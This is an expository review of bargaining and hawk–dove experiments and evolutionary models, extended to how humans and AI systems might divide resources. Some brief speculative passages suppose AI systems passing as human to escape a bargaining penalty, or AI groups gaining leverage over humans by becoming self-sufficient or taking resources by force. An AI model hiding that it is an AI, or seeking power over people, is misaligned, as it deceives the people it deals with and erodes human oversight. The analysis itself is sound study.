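Most of the other experiments use the hawk–dove game from biology, in which each person chooses to be aggressive (a "hawk") or to yield (a "dove"). Two doves share equally, but either could gain by turning aggressive, so their equal split is not an equilibrium. The game is therefore a good test of whether groups come to behave differently, but not of whether they would do so if a stable equal split were available.

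In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) ran such a game with 640 subjects, mostly students at the University of Sydney, in sessions of 16 to 26 people. When two hawks met, each lost 2 Australian dollars, and when two doves met, each got 1 dollar. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk won 2 dollars and the dove got nothing. Subjects played 32 rounds with changing partners.

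In 16 of the sessions, each subject began by drawing a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone. Before each choice, the computer showed the partner's colour. Subjects met their own colour as often as the other one. (Everyone chose among rows, because in separate experiments with a similar game row players had tended to get the better outcome.)

In 15 of the 16 sessions, players of one colour became reliably more aggressive than players of the other when the two met, usually by the middle of the session. Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to the tag model of Axtell, Epstein and Young, and it confirms that people can build a discriminatory convention on a mark they all know is random.

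The result changed when Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis added a third option, which paid two players 3 dollars each if both chose it. Choosing it was risky, because a hawk could win 4 dollars while the partner lost 1. With this option available from the start, only one of eight sessions with colours developed a discriminatory convention. The option may only have slowed the development of such conventions. It also did little to establish fair sharing, since both partners chose it in only about 7% of meetings in these sessions.

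Adding the cooperative option after 32 rounds of the ordinary game had a very different effect. In the sessions where a convention formed, 81% of late meetings between colours still paired a hawk with a dove. Both players chose the cooperative option in nearly 90% of meetings between two members of the disadvantaged colour, but in only 4% of meetings between two members of the advantaged colour. In about half of the meetings within the advantaged colour, both players were aggressive and lost money. This pattern in Sydney was the reverse of the unified elite and divided underclass that Axtell and colleagues had worried about.

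### The same people in one pool and in two groups

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman had 94 students in eight sessions play the hawk–dove game below without visible labels. In this game, an aggressive player earns five times as much as a partner who yields.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| **Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

Each session had twenty two-minute periods, and subjects could switch between the two actions whenever they liked. At every moment, they earned the average payoff of their current action against all their opponents. In ten periods, each subject's opponents were all the other subjects. In the other ten, the computer divided the subjects into two fixed groups, and each subject's opponents were only the members of the opposite group. Subjects were never told which rule applied or which group they belonged to.

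In a single pool, the models predict that two thirds of subjects will be hawks, since both actions then earn 5 on average. Subjects came close to this within seconds. With two groups, the models predict that one will become all hawks and the other all doves. By the end of a period, the share of hawks in the two groups differed by about 60 percentage points. When the same subjects played as a single pool, the shares in those two groups differed by 23 points, about what chance would produce.

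Dividing the subjects into groups raised their average earnings and made those earnings less equal. At the end of a period, they were collecting 77% of the available money when divided and 55% when in one pool. Most of the gain went to the aggressive group.

This is strong evidence that who meets whom can be enough to create inequality between groups. The people and the payoffs stayed the same, and because subjects saw no colours or group names, they could react only to what their current opponents were doing.

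Again, the time subjects have to adjust seems to matter. Oprea and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Friedman in which subjects played only 10 to 16 rounds at a time. With two groups, play came within one player of the predicted separation in 14% of cases. The continuous version gives subjects many more chances to adjust in two minutes, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

What happened in one period also affected the next. The computer gave everyone a random action at the start of each period, and these actions sometimes strongly favoured one group. When they favoured the group that had been aggressive in the previous period, that group stayed ahead about 90% of the time, but when they favoured the other group, the two were about equally likely to end up ahead. Which side gains therefore depends on the population's starting point, as the models predict, but also on expectations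 left over from earlier play.

### How much contact between groups is enough?

People often deal with both their own group and another one. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied what happens when people use the same action with both. The weight of the other group in each person's payoff is κ, which ranges from 0, when people play only within their own group, to 1, when they play only against the other group.

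If the shares of hawks in the two groups are *x* and *y*, a member of the first group faces a hawk with frequency

(1 − κ)*x* + κ*y*.

With the payoffs above, being a hawk gives the higher payoff whenever the frequency of hawks a player meets is below two thirds. Suppose both groups start at two thirds, and *x* then rises by a small amount *d* while *y* falls by the same amount. The first group then meets hawks with frequency 2/3 + (1 − 2κ)*d*. If κ is below one half, its members meet more hawks than before, so the payoff from aggression falls and the difference between the groups shrinks. If κ is above one half, they meet fewer hawks, so the payoff from aggression rises and the difference grows.

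The groups should therefore begin to separate at κ = 1/2, whatever the exact payoffs. Complete separation, with one group all hawks and the other all doves, requires more contact. A dove in that situation faces hawks with frequency κ, so it does better by yielding only if κ exceeds 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, one group should be all hawks and the other a mixture of hawks and doves.

Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ with 144 subjects in Düsseldorf. Each of the six sessions had two groups of twelve, and every subject played one 210-second period at each value. The computer formed new groups for each period. The table compares the groups over the last minute of play.

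| Weight of the other group | Predicted hawks in the two groups | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 20% or 40% | 67% and 67% | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 60% | 100% and 17% | 83 points | About 15 points in three sessions; 31, 37 and 65 in the others |
| 80% | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 100% | 100% and 0% | 100 points | 93 points on average |

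The difference grew between 40% and 60%, and again between 60% and 80%, in every session. The predicted change clearly occurred, but it was less sharp than in the theory, and groups in some sessions needed more contact before they separated. When κ was low, somewhat fewer than the predicted two thirds were hawks.

Most of the remaining deviations at high values of κ came from the disadvantaged group. When subjects played only against the other group, at least 96% of subjects in the advantaged groups played hawk, but so did up to almost 20% of those in the disadvantaged groups. When κ was 80%, the two groups changed places several times in some sessions. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as an attempt by the disadvantaged group to move play towards the outcome it preferred, which fits the models in which people challenge a convention on purpose.

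The payoffs suggest another explanation. A dove who turns aggressive against an all-hawk group gives up 3, while a hawk who yields to an all-dove group gives up 6. Because members of the disadvantaged side give up less by deviating, they might deviate more even if they were only experimenting.

The threshold of one half applies only when people cannot treat the two groups differently. In Sydney, subjects met their own colour half the time, which is at the threshold, yet one colour gained the advantage in nearly every session. Subjects could see the other player's colour, so they could be aggressive towards one colour and yield to the other. More contact within a group should therefore do much less to prevent inequality when the groups are easy to tell apart.

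The same calculation applies to the demand game with demands of 70, 50 and 30, if each person must make the same demand of everybody. A convention in which one group always asks for 70 and the other for 30 is stable if κ is above 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, a member of the poorer group would do better by asking everybody for 70, which would succeed within its own group but fail with the richer group. But unlike in hawk–dove, everyone asking for 50 is stable at every value of κ, so inequality is possible but not inevitable when contact with the other group is frequent.

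### Two people against six

The cultural Red King effect predicts that a minority will often get the smaller share because its members learn faster how to deal with the other group. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, tested this with 112 subjects in 14 sessions. Ten sessions took place online and four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine.

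In each session, the computer assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority for 100 rounds. Subjects met only members of the other group, so minority members played every round, while majority members played about 33 on average. In each meeting, both people asked for either 4 or 6 out of 10, and if both asked for 6, they got nothing. Mohseni and colleagues removed the option of asking for 5 because people in laboratories tend strongly towards fair behaviour. They also didn't tell subjects that there were groups.

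In the first 20 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 almost equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The minority asked for less in nine of the 14 sessions, and the difference exceeded 25 percentage points in seven of those nine. The majority asked for less by that much in only one session.

The growing difference supports the idea that the minority's disadvantage comes from learning, but the result is tentative. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but an experiment of this size would detect an effect that large only 58% of the time. In a simulation with the same group sizes, the majority gained the advantage in 65% of runs, so we should expect many exceptions even if the theory is correct.

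Human groups never became as uniform as simulated ones. Some people asked for 4 throughout, and some kept asking for 6 even when it cost them money. Members of the majority often failed to take advantage of a minority that asked for little, perhaps because they were cautious or disliked getting more than their partner. Asking for 4 also allowed a kind of equality, since two people who both did so got the same amount, though they left 2 unclaimed.

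The experiment did not let participants demand half, so it can show which group is more likely to lose once inequality is unavoidable, but not how often a minority would be at a disadvantage if both sides had that option.

### Playing both sides of the ultimatum game

The experiments described so far vary whom people meet, but none has subjects switch roles in a bargain. In *Putting Yourself in Someone Else's Shoes*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2026) had 1,008 people, representative of Italy's adult population, play the ultimatum game twice, once as proposer and once as receiver, with a different anonymous partner each time. Half began in each role. Subjects did not know in advance that they would play a second time, and they learned the results only at the end.

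The 2022 working paper *Being in Someone Else's Shoes* reports that, on average, proposers offered 4.4 out of 10 points, while receivers insisted on at least 4.8. Receivers who had already been proposers demanded 0.32 points less than those who had not. Proposers who had already been receivers offered 0.17 points more, but the evidence for this difference was weak. The share of bargains that failed fell from 47% in the first game to 41% in the second, though this change could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

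Maggioni and Rossignoli attribute the change to seeing the bargain from the other side. They rule out learning from results because subjects had not seen any results. But nobody in the experiment played the same role twice, so some of the change could come from having thought about the game before, in either role.

Their explanation also differs from how the evolutionary models explain why exchanging roles matters. Young's theorem relies on errors accumulating over a very long time, and the network simulations of Wu, Fu and colleagues rely on the risk that a proposer will lose the role. The Italian experiment was too short for errors to accumulate in this way, and its proposers had no reason to fear losing their role. Most of the change came from receivers accepting less, not from proposers offering more. Experience of both roles may therefore help people reach agreement without making the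 agreed shares much more equal.

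## What do the models predict when AI systems and humans never exchange roles?

AI systems that bargain with people are permanently, and often recognizably, different from them. Under these conditions, one group can keep the larger share for a very long time. A few published models mix human and artificial agents, but the humans in them also bargain with each other. These models use the ultimatum game, where exchanging roles does less for equality than it does in the demand game.

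### How ultimatum-game models treat roles

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), every player is equally likely to be proposer or receiver. Each player has an amount it offers as proposer and a minimum it accepts as receiver. Strategies that earn more become more common, with small random changes. Although players constantly exchange roles, their offers and minimums both fall almost to zero.

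In the model by Nowak and colleagues, fair offers spread only when proposers can find out what a receiver has accepted before. A proposer who learns that someone once took a small share offers that share again, so receivers known for accepting little earn less. In a simpler version with only a high and a low offer, a population of fair players becomes stable if proposers reduce their offers even slightly to people who would accept the low one. If proposers always know who would accept the low offer, fair players take over.

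*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) kept proposers and receivers in separate populations. Proposers could offer 1 to 40 of 40 units, and each receiver had a minimum they would accept. When all strategies started out equally common, the replicator dynamics led to offers of 9 units, or 22.5%. A receiver who insists on 9 loses only when a proposer offers less, so as low offers die out, there is hardly any pressure left against insisting.

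Gale and colleagues then had a small fraction of each population choose at random. Offers stayed at 9 units if receivers chose at random at least ten times as often as proposers. They fell to 7 units if both groups chose at random equally often, and to 1 unit if proposers did so at least a hundred times as often as receivers. Gale and colleagues expected receivers to make more mistakes than proposers, because a receiver loses little by wrongly refusing a small offer.

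Receivers with fixed roles in Gale and colleagues' model therefore got more per bargain than receivers in the basic model of Nowak and colleagues, where everyone took turns. The difference may come from how strategies change in the two models rather than from fixed roles. In Gale and colleagues' model, a confused receiver is equally likely to adopt any of the forty minimums, which keeps adding demanding receivers to the population. In Nowak and colleagues' model, strategies change only in small steps.

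### Artificial agents that nudge people

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) adds a minority of artificial agents to a population of simulated humans who take either role at random. The humans imitate each other, while the artificial agents follow a fixed design meant to make the humans fairer. As receivers, the agents are more likely to accept higher offers. As proposers, they estimate the lowest share each human would accept and offer exactly that, so a human with a higher minimum gets more from them.

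When there were 100 humans and artificial agents made up a tenth of each human's partners, the population could reach any of three outcomes, each with a substantial basin of attraction. In the first, humans became fairer to everyone. In the second, the nudge failed and offers fell to zero. In the third, humans made reasonable offers that the artificial agents accepted, but set their own minimums so high that they refused every offer from another human.

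The third outcome lasts because people in the model change their strategies in small steps. Suppose all the people offer 30% and refuse anything below 95%. Someone who lowers their minimum to 94% still refuses every human offer and now gets slightly less from the artificial agents. They would do much better by dropping it straight to 30%, because they would then get 30% from everybody instead of 95% from one partner in ten. Cimpeanu and Stewart also found that designers could avoid this outcome by making the artificial agents accept an equal split only half the time and lower offers less often than that.

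### AI agents locked into one role

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) removes the exchange of roles. One population proposes, another receives, and nobody moves between them. Each contains 100 humans and some number of AI agents. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1 of the resource. Strict receivers refuse 0.1, and lenient ones accept it. Humans copy members of their own population, including the AI agents, and are more likely to copy those who earn more. The AI agents never change their behaviour.

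Receivers always accept a fair offer, which leaves the proposer with 0.5. A low offer leaves the proposer with 0.9 if the receiver is lenient and nothing otherwise. If a fraction *s* of receivers is lenient, a low offer earns 0.9 × *s* on average. This is more than a fair offer earns only if *s* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Receivers face no such threshold. Strict and lenient receivers get the same from fair proposers, but lenient ones also get 0.1 from all other proposers. A human receiver therefore never does worse by being lenient in this model. Without AI agents, the simulated humans mostly ended up making low offers and accepting them.

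Song and colleagues tried three kinds of AI agent:

- **Generous proposers** offer 0.5 to everyone. Strict receivers gain nothing from this that lenient ones don't also get, and it doesn't change what human proposers earn. These agents can only serve as examples for human proposers to copy.
- **Strict receivers** refuse low offers, which makes such offers less profitable for human proposers. Human receivers sometimes copy them too. Once all proposers are fair, being strict costs nothing, so strict behaviour can spread.
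- **Predicting proposers** know each receiver's minimum and offer 0.5 to strict receivers and 0.1 to lenient ones. If every human proposer makes low offers, a strict receiver earns more than a lenient one once over a fifth of proposers are of this kind.

The results depend on how closely people's copying follows earnings, which Song and colleagues call the intensity of selection.

| AI agents added | When copying is almost random | When people nearly always copy higher earners |
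|---|---|---|
| Generous proposers | One makes human proposers fair and some human receivers strict | No effect on either group |
| Strict receivers | One makes both human groups fair | About 58 make both groups fair |
| Predicting proposers | One makes full fairness more likely | About 8 make both groups fair |

Under the strongest selection, generous proposers helped when strict AI receivers were also present. Any mixture of the two totaling 58 was enough, such as 38 proposers and 20 receivers.

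The ranking in the last column is more reliable than the numbers. With 58 strict AI receivers and 100 lenient humans, 63% of receivers still accept a low offer, so low offers earn more than fair ones. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 strict AI receivers. Eight predicting agents are likewise only about 7% of all proposers. Chance can still make fair offers spread under these conditions, but solving the published equations exactly gives thresholds of about 76 and 13 instead of 58 and 8. Rounding may explain the difference, because some of the probabilities are near 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the smallest number ordinary software can represent.

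Song and colleagues also varied the offers and the intensity of selection. Both human groups became fair in about 88% of cases with generous proposers and strict receivers, but in only about 50% with predicting proposers. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first set of cases includes many with large numbers of both kinds of AI agent.

A selfish AI proposer with the same information would behave just like a predicting one. It would get 0.5 instead of nothing by making a fair offer to a strict receiver, and 0.9 instead of 0.5 by making a low offer to a lenient one. Fair offers therefore spread in this version because people learn to reject low ones, even if the AI agents care only about their own share. This resembles the full-information case of Nowak and colleagues and depends on an equally strong assumption, because Song and colleagues let their agents predict every receiver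 perfectly.

The model gives little direct guidance on whether AI systems as a group would take more than humans, because each AI agent is on the same side as 100 humans and Song and colleagues measure only how fairly the humans behave. The model does show that receivers in a permanent role don't have to end up with the small share if enough of them refuse it.

### Do AI agents form conventions at all?

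Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can develop conventions without being told to. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested populations of 24 agents, each population running on a single LLM. In every round, two random agents each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, but the instructions didn't mention a population.

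All four LLMs tested settled on a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one. The game has no roles, and both agents gain equally from any match. The experiment therefore shows that LLM agents can form conventions, but it doesn't show how they would divide a resource.

In the models of Young and of Axtell and colleagues, chance decides which of two equally good conventions a population reaches first. The LLM populations, by contrast, favoured some letters over others, even when single agents without any memories showed no preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that this bias grew with population size until populations that reached a convention always reached the same one. This took only two agents for some word pairs and about 10,000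 for others. The favoured word also depended on the LLM. When the choice was between "her" and "his", two LLMs settled on "her" and two on "his", although their agents had started with nearly identical preferences.

If LLM agents reacted to people in an equally uniform way, chance might not decide which side gained, and many separate markets using the same LLM could end up with the same convention. Nobody has tested this, and the populations in these experiments contained no humans.

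Barrie and Törnberg argued that LLMs in such experiments may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter to choose. They accepted that the problem could be serious for the ultimatum game. In their informal tests, most LLMs said they had based their choices on the published literature.

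This matters for results such as those in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), where LLM proposers offered 41 out of 100 on average, close to what people offer. The LLMs may have learned that figure from reports of human experiments. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that agents who converge on the same behaviour may just be imitating each other, without shared expectations about how others will act.

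### AI systems and humans as two groups

No published model covers this case directly, so the conclusions below about AI systems and humans as groups are inferences unless a study is cited. The starting point is the demand game with AI systems on one side, humans on the other, and demands of 70, 50 and 30. If the two groups were otherwise alike, either could end up with 70. In the very long run they would share equally most of the time, but it could take extremely long to get there. Each of the following differences between the groups changes these predictions.

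### Can each side tell who it is dealing with?

Lasting discrimination requires that agents can tell the groups apart or that they deal only with the other group. Experiments show that people treat partners differently when they can identify them as AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) compares the opening offers of players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. Human proposers offered an average of 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. AI proposers similarly offered 3.23 and 2.58.

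The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds, so players probably brought it with them, whereas in the models discrimination develops from small chance events. The pattern also appears outside bargaining. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, including the ultimatum game.

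The disadvantage isn't inevitable. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with fair LLM agents about as much as with other people, whether or not they knew their partner was a machine. Those games tested cooperation rather than the division of a resource, but the results suggest that people respond to how an AI behaves as well as to knowing that it is an AI.

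AI agents can also discriminate in the other direction. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, placed 64 LLM agents in two arbitrary groups and had each agent divide points between two others. The agents favoured their own group, but this bias disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. It could return when agents doubted that their counterparts were human.

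Visible labels allow an unequal convention to form but don't determine which side gains. Measured differences in bargaining currently favour humans, because both people and AI agents offer less to opponents labelled AI. AI systems that could pass as human would avoid this disadvantage, much as changeable tags helped the weaker group in the simulations.

### Can anyone change sides?

An AI system cannot become human, but it can buy in one bargain and sell in the next. If AI systems and humans each bought as often as they sold, the advantage from a convention favouring sellers would average out between them. A convention favouring AI systems would still leave humans at a disadvantage, whether they were buying or selling.

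Young's theorem on mixing may therefore offer less protection than it seems. It applies when the same agents are sometimes in the favoured position and sometimes in the other. If people respond to whether a partner is artificial, swapping buyer and seller roles doesn't provide this mixing. Permanent group membership favours neither group at the start, but it makes any advantage last longer over individual lifetimes.

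An AI system may also bargain on behalf of a person. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, versions of Claude represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long market among employees. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part. On average, sellers represented by the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item than those represented by the weaker Haiku. Buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth a little over $20.

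In the experiment, the stronger model helped whichever side it represented, and the gains went to people. The relevant groups in such a market would be people with better agents and people with worse ones, rather than humans and AI systems. People could move between those groups by getting a better agent, if they could afford one and noticed that they needed it. However, participants did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage.

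### Who loses more when a bargain fails?

The models consistently predict a larger share for the side that would get more if bargaining failed. Suppose a company's AI system and a customer are dividing 100. If they fail to agree, the AI system can still get 40 from another customer, while the customer gets nothing. The Nash bargaining solution then gives the company (100 + 40 − 0)/2 = 70. If the customer had the fallback of 40 and the company had none, the customer would get 70.

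Which side has the better alternative depends on who is bargaining through the AI system and what other options they have. An AI system that has no use for money may not lose anything itself when a bargain fails, but its owner or user does. When a large company uses an AI system to deal with individuals, the company will often have the better alternative, because losing one customer matters less to it than the deal matters to the customer.

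Attitudes to risk could add to this, since a more cautious group gets a smaller share in Young's model. If companies train their AI systems to maximise average earnings while people remain cautious, the AI side would gain. If a company instead made its AI system more cautious than its customers, people would gain.

### Who adapts faster?

Before a convention forms, the cultural Red King effect often favours the group that learns more slowly, but it isn't obvious whether that would be AI systems or people. A deployed LLM usually keeps the same parameters until its developer updates it, so it may react quickly to what it sees in a conversation and still begin the next one with the same tendencies. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) attributes some LLM agents' tendency to stay close to their initial norm to this kind of learning, because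 they did not explicitly copy more successful agents. (The agents were sharing a natural resource, not bargaining over how to divide one.) But in the letter-matching experiment, agents running on one of the LLMs reacted quickly, repeating a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switching after a failure 97.3% of the time.

The relative numbers of AI agents and people also matter. If AI agents become so common that people bargain with them all day, while each AI agent mostly deals with other AI agents, people will have more experience of AI bargaining habits than AI agents have of human ones. With demands of 60, 50 and 40, the Red King effect would then tend to favour the AI agents. If the AI agents pooled all their records, each would have far more experience to learn from, which in Young's model would also give them a larger share.

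Once a convention exists, coordinated change matters more. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter from the rest of the population. Changing the convention took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the LLM and the letter. Some populations abandoned a convention without any such agents.

Large groups whose members act independently struggle to overturn a convention on purpose, as in Hwang and colleagues' example. A developer, however, can change thousands of copies of an AI system with one update. Whoever controls the copies could use this advantage to demand a larger share or to offer equal terms. People can also coordinate, through strikes or boycotts, but it takes more effort.

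### Does each side still need the other?

A bargain lasts only if both sides get more from it than they could get alone. Suppose people and AI systems are dividing 100, and people could get 60 alone while the AI systems could get nothing. An equal split could not last because it would give people only 50, and the Nash solution would give them 80. If instead the AI systems could get 80 alone and people 10, every workable agreement would give the AI systems between 80 and 90, and the Nash solution would give them 85.

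For now, AI systems depend on people for electricity, computers and maintenance, while people can still do many things without AI. This favours humans as a group, although individuals may already depend heavily on a particular AI service. The advantage would shrink if AI systems learned to maintain themselves and do more of people's work. If the amounts that the two sides could get by acting alone added up to more than 100, no division of the 100 would give both a reason to agree.

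In the demand game, either side can block the other from getting a share. A group that could take the resource by force would not need an agreement, so none of the results about equal splits would apply. People whose share shrinks to almost nothing would lose little by refusing, like Grafen's intruders, but refusing has an effect only if the other side needs their cooperation.

### Are the AI's strategies learned or designed?

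In the evolutionary models, demands have to spread by being successful, but AI developers can choose a demand directly. If every AI system always demanded 50, a human who wanted to earn as much as possible would also demand 50. Two groups that never exchange roles could therefore share equally from the start. If every AI system always demanded 70, the human's best reply would be to demand 30, even if the two groups had equal bargaining power.

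A group that never adapts is the extreme case of a slow learner. It can choose the division, as long as the other side prefers that division to no agreement. The designer of an AI system can therefore decide which side the division favours. Competition between developers may limit this freedom, because customers may prefer agents that get them more money.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs refused low ultimatum offers unless researchers told them to act as pure maximisers. The same LLM can therefore act as a strict or lenient receiver, depending on its instructions. In Song and colleagues' terms, an instruction to accept every positive offer would remove the refusals that make strict AI receivers effective.

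*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with LLMs and with agents programmed to maximise their expected gains. In each game, three players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain and one LLM, GPT-4o, achieved 62%. The programmed agents achieved up to 80%, even though their proposals were more selfish and many were refused. People's proposals looked fairer than GPT-4o's, but other players refused them more often. GPT-4o tended to propose trades that gave its partners a substantial gain.

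The experiment used LLMs from 2024, and each group contained only one kind of player. A tendency to make concessions could help an LLM reach agreements with other LLMs but cost it money against people. The experiment did not test this, and LLMs that are newer or have different instructions may behave differently.

People may also not adapt as the models predict. In a small experiment in *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics* (2026), LLMs proposed keeping either 60% or 90%. People accepted all but one of the 60–40 offers and refused every 90–10 offer. When people proposed, they always offered half. If people kept refusing very unequal terms, an AI system designed to make as much money as possible would have a reason to offer more.

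*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that classical game theory's assumption that all players have the same general kind of beliefs and desires does not hold for interactions between humans and AI. Evolutionary models depend less on this assumption because they need only rules for how behaviour changes. But they usually give both groups the same rule, while people may learn from experience and AI systems may change when a developer releases an update.

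Developers could also build a concern for fairness into an AI's preferences instead of fixing its demands. Torsell's fair-minded players did well without knowing their partners' preferences, but they all came from one population. In a model by Kim and Lee that he describes, fair-minded preferences spread when players knew each other's type, but not reliably when they were unsure of it. People cannot easily prove what they want, but a developer might be able to publish an AI system's instructions or let outsiders test it, which would let people know before bargaining whether it would insist on an equal split.
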